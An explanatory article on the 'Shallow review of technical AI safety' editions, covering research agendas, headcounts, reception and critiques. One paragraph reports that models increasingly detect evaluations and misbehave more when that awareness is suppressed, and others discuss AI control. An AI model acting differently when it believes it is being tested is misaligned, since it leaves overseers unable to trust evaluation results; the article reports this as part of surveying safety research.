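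In character training, developers try to give a model a stable personality, with traits such as honesty and empathy and without flattery. The 2025 edition says this should work better if the personalities a model can adopt share some structure that researchers can map.

At least three works, including Adele Lopez's essay *The Rise of Parasitic AI*, appear under both character training and one of the other two agendas. Adding up the agendas' outputs would count these works twice.

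The multi-agent group of agendas has a precedent in the 2023 edition. That edition had an entry, with four FTEs, for the Alignment of Complex Systems group's work on how language models interact with each other. The 2024 edition moved that work to the graveyard. In 2025, Alignment of Complex Systems and its leader, Jan Kulveit, were among the names listed under "Theory for aligning multiple AIs".

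A smaller new entry, "Hyperstition studies", covers a feedback loop in which stories about AI behavior become training data, which then shapes how AI systems behave. This work continued into 2026 with the LessWrong post *Pretraining on Aligned AI Data Dramatically Reduces Misalignment—Even After Post-Training*, published on 19 January.

### How the authors read the changes

In 2023, Leech saw the big laboratories betting on scalable oversight. The bet depended on there being no huge jumps in capability and no irreversible misgeneralisation, in which a model learns the wrong lesson from training and nobody can undo it.

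The later lists don't show whether he was right about the laboratories. The five entries under "Make AI solve it" in 2025 have only 25 outputs, but companies don't have to publish what they are working on.

The 2024 "Shallow review" described a continuing shift from alignment, which means giving models the right aims, to control, which means limiting the damage if their aims are wrong. One commenter thought this looked like giving up on alignment. Another replied that control widens the safety margin, because it gives people a chance to catch a model that is just capable enough to be dangerous.

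The entries give some support to this reading. In 2024 the control entry named only Redwood Research and its collaborators. By 2025 it also named the UK's AI Security Institute, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The headcounts don't help test the reading, because the 2025 range of 5–50 includes the 2024 estimate of 9.

Leech published his third editorial, *AI in 2025* (2025), on 7 December 2025, ten days before the review. He called it "subjective impressions plus one new graph plus 300 links", and much of it is about capabilities. He thought AI had become much more impressive that year but not proportionally more useful. Models had improved at what developers trained them for, such as coding and vision, but he saw little sign that they were generalising far beyond it. He was judging the models of late 2025, and AI has advanced a great deal since.

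Leech wrote that the world's actual safety strategy was still iterative alignment, using a stack of techniques that everyone admits are weak individually. Outsiders can't test the whole stack because the companies don't say what is in it.

He said the great safety discovery of the year was that bad behaviours are correlated in current models. He thought this was dangerous but good news overall, because developers might be able to improve all of those behaviours together. It also made him less sure that character training was separate from alignment and less important.

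He was less hopeful about evals because models increasingly detect when they are being tested. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 58% of the time, compared with 22% for the earlier Opus 4.1. When Anthropic suppressed this awareness by altering the model's activations, its rate of misbehaviour in scenarios designed to elicit it rose from 0% to between 1% and 9%. A clean test result could therefore partly reflect the model's awareness of being tested.

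Leech wanted to give a single number showing whether the year had made the world safer, weighing better safety methods against more dangerous capabilities, but he wrote that he couldn't.

### What the counts can show

The "Shallow review of technical AI safety" had about 200 links in 2023, 300 in 2024 and 800 in 2025, by its own count. It gives two reasons for the last jump, "We looked harder and the field has grown", and puts the field's growth at around 20% a year. It doesn't specify whether this refers to people, papers or money.

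If the 20% growth refers to people, and each person produced as many papers as before, the 300 links would have grown to 360. That accounts for 60 of the 500 extra links and leaves 440 unexplained. For higher productivity to explain the rest, each researcher would have had to produce about 2.2 times as many papers as the year before. The much wider search in 2025 is more likely to be the main cause. Even with the authors' lower total of about 700 links, 340 would remain unexplained.

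The apparent fall in iterative alignment is equally unreliable. The 2025 estimate of "over 500" FTEs is a lower bound, so it is compatible with the previous year's 1,000 or more. The category's boundaries also moved, so the estimate could have halved without anyone changing jobs. In 2024 its outputs included deliberative alignment, an OpenAI method for training models to reason about written safety rules. In 2025 that method is under "Model specs and constitutions", and synthetic data for alignment, which also feeds into training, has its own entry with 50–150 FTEs.

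The number of outputs doesn't track headcount either. The website's page *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025), on using simple interpretability tools for immediate safety problems, estimates 30–60 FTEs and lists three outputs. Emergent misalignment has 17 outputs from an estimated 10–50 FTEs. Counting the names in an entry wouldn't give a reliable headcount, because those under pragmatic interpretability include Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic.

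Researchers can also lose confidence in an agenda that still has a long list of outputs. Sparse coding, which breaks a network's internal activity into separate features that people can interpret, has 44 outputs in 2025, more than any other entry except red-teaming. That year, Google DeepMind's interpretability team published negative results for sparse autoencoders, the main tool for this work, and said it was giving them lower priority.

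## Who uses the review, and the objections to it

*Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2024* is for people trying to look up something they half remember, new researchers who want to know their options and the standing criticisms, and policy staff who need to find somebody to ask. Its authors also hoped that funders would use it to see what others had already paid for. In *Shallow review of AI safety 2024*, his fundraising page for that edition, Leech guessed that putting all the links in one place was perhaps half of the value.

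There is plenty of evidence that researchers and newcomers read the review, but much less that it changed what anyone did.

### Recorded uses

Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, added the first edition to the site's "curated" list of posts promoted by staff, and wrote that posts like it should come out every few months. At the end of 2024 it became eligible for the site's yearly review, in which users vote on which older posts have held up best. *Voting results for the 2023 review* ranks it 45th, one place above Vanessa Kosoy's status report on her learning-theoretic agenda. LessWrong features the top fifty or so posts prominently for a year. The vote shows that readers still valued the first edition after a year, but it doesn't show what they used it for.

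The comments under *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment & safety* are more specific. One researcher who had been away from alignment for six months and wanted to set up a new research agenda found the list especially useful. Another reader said they came back to the post for a reminder of what different organisations were pursuing. A commenter from MATS, a training programme for new alignment researchers, called the list "great for our Summer 2024 Program planning". The commenter didn't explain what MATS would do differently, and began by thanking Leech for his praise of the programme, which he had said works well and had recommended to donors.

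Leech told donors that the first edition was a standard introductory resource at 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation. He was asking for money at the time, but links on the EA Forum suggest that people do recommend the review to newcomers. In July 2025, three comments in a thread for questions to career advisers linked to the 2024 edition, as had a comment in May on someone's request for AI safety career advice. It is unknown whether the review affected anyone's choice of work.

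Independent scholarly use is harder to find. *Ten Hard Problems in Artificial Intelligence We Must Get Right* (2024) cites the first edition, but Leech is also that paper's first author.

Several funders have paid for the review itself. Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher who also gives out grants through Manifund, funded the cheapest version of the 2024 update, which Leech had priced at $8,000 for 80 hours of work. Nanda thought such lists were useful to newcomers mainly because they put every area worth considering in one place, with key links. Leech had persuaded him that the old post still got enough traffic to justify an update, although Nanda wasn't convinced that much had changed since 2023.

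Richardson's *What makes a good "regrant"?* lists the review among Manifund's favourite grants because the grant led Open Philanthropy and others to add money. Matt Putz of Open Philanthropy gave a slightly different account, saying he learned of the project from a post by Manifund's Austin Chen, apparently *5 homegrown EA projects seeking small donors*. The review's authors had hoped funders would use its entries to decide which agendas to back or drop, but no funder seems to have said publicly that they did so.

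The clearest effect recorded in the comments is that the review may have discouraged one reader from writing a more opinionated survey. The reader agreed with another commenter that such a survey would be valuable, and said they would consider writing one if the shallow review didn't already exist. Someone replied that the two kinds of review serve different purposes and that the shallow review shouldn't stop anyone from writing an opinionated one.

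### Length and scope

The 2024 editorial reports that one commenter thought the authors shouldn't do the review at all, because its length fools people into thinking there has been lots of progress. The authors disagreed, but warned that "activity is not the same as progress" and that readers would have to consider whether the work helps.

Someone who searches for a single entry, as the authors expect most readers to do, is unlikely to see that warning. The 2025 edition also lists the number of outputs beside each agenda, which makes it easier to mistake volume for progress. A commenter on the 2024 edition asked for a summary that fit on one screen, perhaps a table with the orthodox alignment problems along one side. The problems page on the website for *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025* comes fairly close, but it counts the agendas aimed at each problem without measuring their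 progress.

A longer argument concerned what the list leaves out. A commenter in 2023 objected that choosing a few projects familiar to LessWrong readers was "just reinforcing the bubble". The commenter pointed to sixteen projects that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) had funded under its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme. Each project had a team of academics at American universities and between $250,000 and $800,000 in funding.

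Leech replied that, of the people in the programme, only Sharon Li struck him as doing work relevant to AGI, and asked to be corrected if he was wrong. The commenter thought most of the projects looked potentially relevant from their abstracts. They also argued that the sharp line between safety for AGI and safety for current systems was controversial. Open Philanthropy was a partner in the programme and its staff helped evaluate proposals, so it seemed unlikely to have selected many irrelevant ones.

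The 2024 edition gave the programme an entry, describing it as roughly classical safety engineering applied to AI, with at least ten full-time equivalents and $18 million granted that year. The entry's critiques field contains only the word "zoop". In *Shallow review of technical AI safety 2025*, the programme no longer has its own entry, but its initials appear in the "see also" line for guaranteed-safe AI, an agenda that aims for systems whose outputs come with quantitative safety guarantees. The agenda's outputs include a report on an NSF workshop.

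The authors widened their search for academic papers after 2023, but academic programmes still had no secure place on the list. Cost may be part of the reason, since Leech's 2024 budget included a section on academic and "outgroup" work only in the most expensive version, at $17,000.

The same commenter wanted the review to cover the science of governance and cooperation, and Leech added a line about one group of such projects. He left out most of the rest because the post was "already unmanageable" without policy and political economy. He said readers should not take his choice of scope as indifference.

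Another reader suspected that most of the alignment work that will eventually matter is being done under other names, such as differential geometry or control theory, and that people will recognise the connection only later. If so, better search terms would not be enough to find this work, because the authors would have to know in advance which mathematics would be useful.

The 2025 edition acknowledges a related bias towards work that is ready to publish. It says it tries to include early-stage ideas but mostly captures "legible work on legible problems", meaning things that someone could already write a paper about. It focuses on papers and blog posts and leaves out most of what circulates in private documents and Discord chats. A funder looking for neglected ideas therefore can't use the list to distinguish an idea that ten people are discussing privately from one that nobody has had,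 because both are missing.

One commenter predicted in 2023 that the first edition would be "a rare moment of clarity", because updates would take a lot of effort and people would now have a reason to influence how they appeared in the list. There are mild signs of this in the later comments, where researchers ask for their work to be added, including one without funding who asked for a place in the spreadsheet. Leech had said that people were named in entries to help the reader, not to honour them, but a researcher without funding may still gain a good deal from being named.

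### Critiques instead of verdicts

Some readers wanted more judgement. One proposed a survey that would cover the whole field from a single perspective and set out the assumptions on which each agenda depends. In their view, the field already had enough different outlooks but lacked convergence between the people who held them, and it often wasn't clear what two sides disagreed about or whether they meant the same thing in different words. The commenter admitted that such a survey would be less impartial and would require its authors to understand every agenda deeply.

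Another commenter had written about three opinionated accounts of other people's agendas. Each took about 100 hours just to state clearly why the commenter disagreed. At that rate, covering the 55 entries in the 2023 list would take 5,500 hours, or about three years of full-time work, and much of the list would be out of date before the survey was finished. Nanda thought a list without many opinions was more useful to newcomers unless its author had excellent taste.

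Leech and his coauthors link to other people's critiques instead, so a reader who wants an assessment depends on how good those critiques are, and they vary a lot. A commenter on the 2024 edition called Adam Gleave's critique of guaranteed-safe AI "mostly just vibes" and asked the authors to remove it. According to the commenter, Gleave gave no reasons for doubting that the ambitious versions were achievable, and didn't explain why he thought a paper on a Bayesian oracle, a related proposal, avoided the hard parts of the problem.

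One author kept the critique but added a footnote summarizing the objection, and the commenter accepted this. In the 2025 edition, the critiques field for the agenda contains only four linked names, "Zvi, Gleave, Dickson, Greenblatt". Readers have to follow the links to find out which offer detailed arguments.

The same commenter had a stronger case about another link. The review had listed a comment by Nate Soares of MIRI as a critique of this line of work, but Soares had written that he was only trying to restate the idea. The commenter had also raised this under the 2023 edition. The 2025 edition does not name Soares in its list of critiques of this work. An expert would probably have spotted the mistake at once, but the newcomers for whom the review collects these critiques could easily have taken Soares for an opponent of the work.

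### A map arranged by problem

A postdoc at the Center for Human-Compatible AI posted a different map of technical AI safety on the EA Forum in 2025. It has 31 topics in eight groups, and the postdoc describes the last group, which includes fairness and user interface design, as less associated with safety. Each topic has a short description, and about a third also have a few examples. The map doesn't include headcounts, funders or lists of recent papers. The postdoc warned that the map was probably biased towards the areas they knew best.

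Several topics on the postdoc's map have no entry of their own in the 2025 "Shallow review", including privacy, watermarking and uncertainty quantification (estimating how confident a system should be). The last of these helps to explain the argument over the NSF programme. The review's 2024 entry for the programme named a project called "Conformal Safe Reinforcement Learning". The postdoc lists conformal prediction, a statistical method for attaching reliable error bounds to a model's answers, under uncertainty quantification, and safe reinforcement learning is the next topic on the map. The project fits easily on a map arranged by technical problem, but in the review it needed either an entry for its funder or a mention under somebody else's agenda.

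The 2025 review also gives some areas more space than the postdoc's map does. Theory has nine entries in the review but little more than one topic on the map, agent foundations, which sits beside formal verification and program synthesis. Emergent misalignment and character training have no topics of their own on the map. In these areas, a recognisable group of people has recently produced a run of papers, and a list of agendas captures that kind of work well.

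A commenter on the 2023 edition suggested a third arrangement, a grid of twenty cells. One axis would run from a single AI system to a whole society of humans and AIs, and the other from basic research through training and deployment to long-term social effects. The commenter thought almost every cell was interesting and some were severely under-explored. A grid like this would show where nobody is working, which a list of active agendas can't do. The closest thing in the review is the website's count of agendas for each orthodox problem, which is zero for one of the thirteen problems.

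Official bodies also produce lists of research priorities. Casper and Mindermann (2026) led the writing of *Singapore Consensus 2026* after researchers met for an international exchange on AI safety that May. Its steering committee of fourteen included Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Andrew Yao. Such a document has a standing with governments that a LessWrong post lacks, but the review is still more useful to a newcomer looking for the few people who work on a particular idea.

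### From an annual post towards a live map

Since the first edition, readers have asked for a format that is easier to update. In 2023, one suggested a community wiki where researchers could describe their own work, but worried about how to keep out illegitimate entries. Another proposed a set of documents, each owned by a researcher in the relevant area, with a maintainer who would nudge people and reassign a topic if its owner lost interest. The founders of the site AI-Plans replied that they were already collecting agendas and inviting criticism of them.

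A commenter on the 2024 edition asked for a "living document" on GitHub, where people could propose changes to their own entries and anyone could see the history. The next edition came with a repository, but readers are still asked to report errors in the post's comments.

The Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) and its founder, Ozzie Gooen, built the website for the 2025 edition. Visitors can go straight to one category or agenda, which makes the review's length much less of a problem. But the entries still go out of date. When a reader offered to help present the review in future, one of the authors replied that they were thinking of making it "real-time rather than annual" and would talk once they had recovered.

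In 2025 Leech wrote on his Manifund profile that he wanted to fund "things like my Shallow Review of the field but better". He has since agreed to cover the full cost of a new edition by Stephen McAleese and other contributors to earlier editions. He declared his conflict of interest and said that neither he nor Arb would take any of the money. One of his reasons for an update was that theoretical work had returned during the year.

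Leech also considered whether people still needed to write the review. He wrote that anyone could now get an AI system to produce a version. Software had produced poor categories for the 2025 edition, but he thought it was worth testing again, though he expected the team would still have to redo much of the classification by hand. He welcomed other surveys of the same kind, including the forthcoming "1000 Years of AI Safety", but did not regard them as replacements.

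The new edition does not seem to have come out as of 5 December 2026. That isn't late for the series, since the last two editions came out in the second half of December.
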